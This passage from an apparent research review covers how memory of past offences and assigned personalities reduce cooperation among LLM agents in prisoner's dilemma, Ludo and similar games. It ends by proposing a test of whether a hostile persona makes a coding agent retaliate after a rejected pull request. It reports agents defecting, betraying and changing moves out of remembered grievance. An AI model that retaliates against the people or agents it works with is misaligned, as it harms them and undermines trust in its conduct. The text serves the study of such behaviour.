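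With longer records, the models' written reasoning contained fewer words about trust and lasting cooperation but about as many about betrayal and risk, so the models didn't seem to become more vengeful. Reasoning at length could also reduce cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered immediately but did so only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Telling an agent to think carefully about a dispute before replying could therefore make it less cooperative if the record it has to consider is mostly old offences.

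These players had no personas. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to testing persona and memory together. In its simulations, 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a map and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent had random scores for the Big Five personality traits in one version, while the prompt in the other didn't mention personality.

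| Past rounds remembered with each neighbour | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The personality scores lowered cooperation by only 6 percentage points when agents had no memory, but by 57 points when they remembered one round. An experimenter who tested personas only on agents without memory would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

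The cause is probably a few difficult agents. More agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55), and Hishiki and colleagues think the disagreeable or neurotic ones started distrust that then spread through memory. They didn't test this by running a world where every agent had a kind personality. They also asked agents to explain each decision in terms of their personality and past interactions, so the effect may be smaller in agents without that reminder. As in split or steal, agents may also betray others for reasons other than revenge.

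*LUDOBENCH* (2026) isolates the effect of remembering a wrong more cleanly, using the board game Ludo. Models chose a move, then chose again on the same board after being told that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move 33% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 20%, while the other four models did so 6% of the time or less. A remembered wrong can therefore affect some models even when it has no bearing on the best move. The figures include any change of move, so some of the changes may not have been retaliation.

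None of these studies measured whether persona drift makes an agent more likely to retaliate in a dispute, and no other work from 2026 appears to have done so. An experimenter could test this by rejecting the same pull request at the start of a session, after 100 rounds of bug fixing, and after 100 rounds of argument. Half the agents would keep their notes on an earlier quarrel, and half would have neutral notes of the same length. Running each version with both Rathbun's persona file and the default one would show whether the hostile persona fades during ordinary work and whether notes on the quarrel bring it back.
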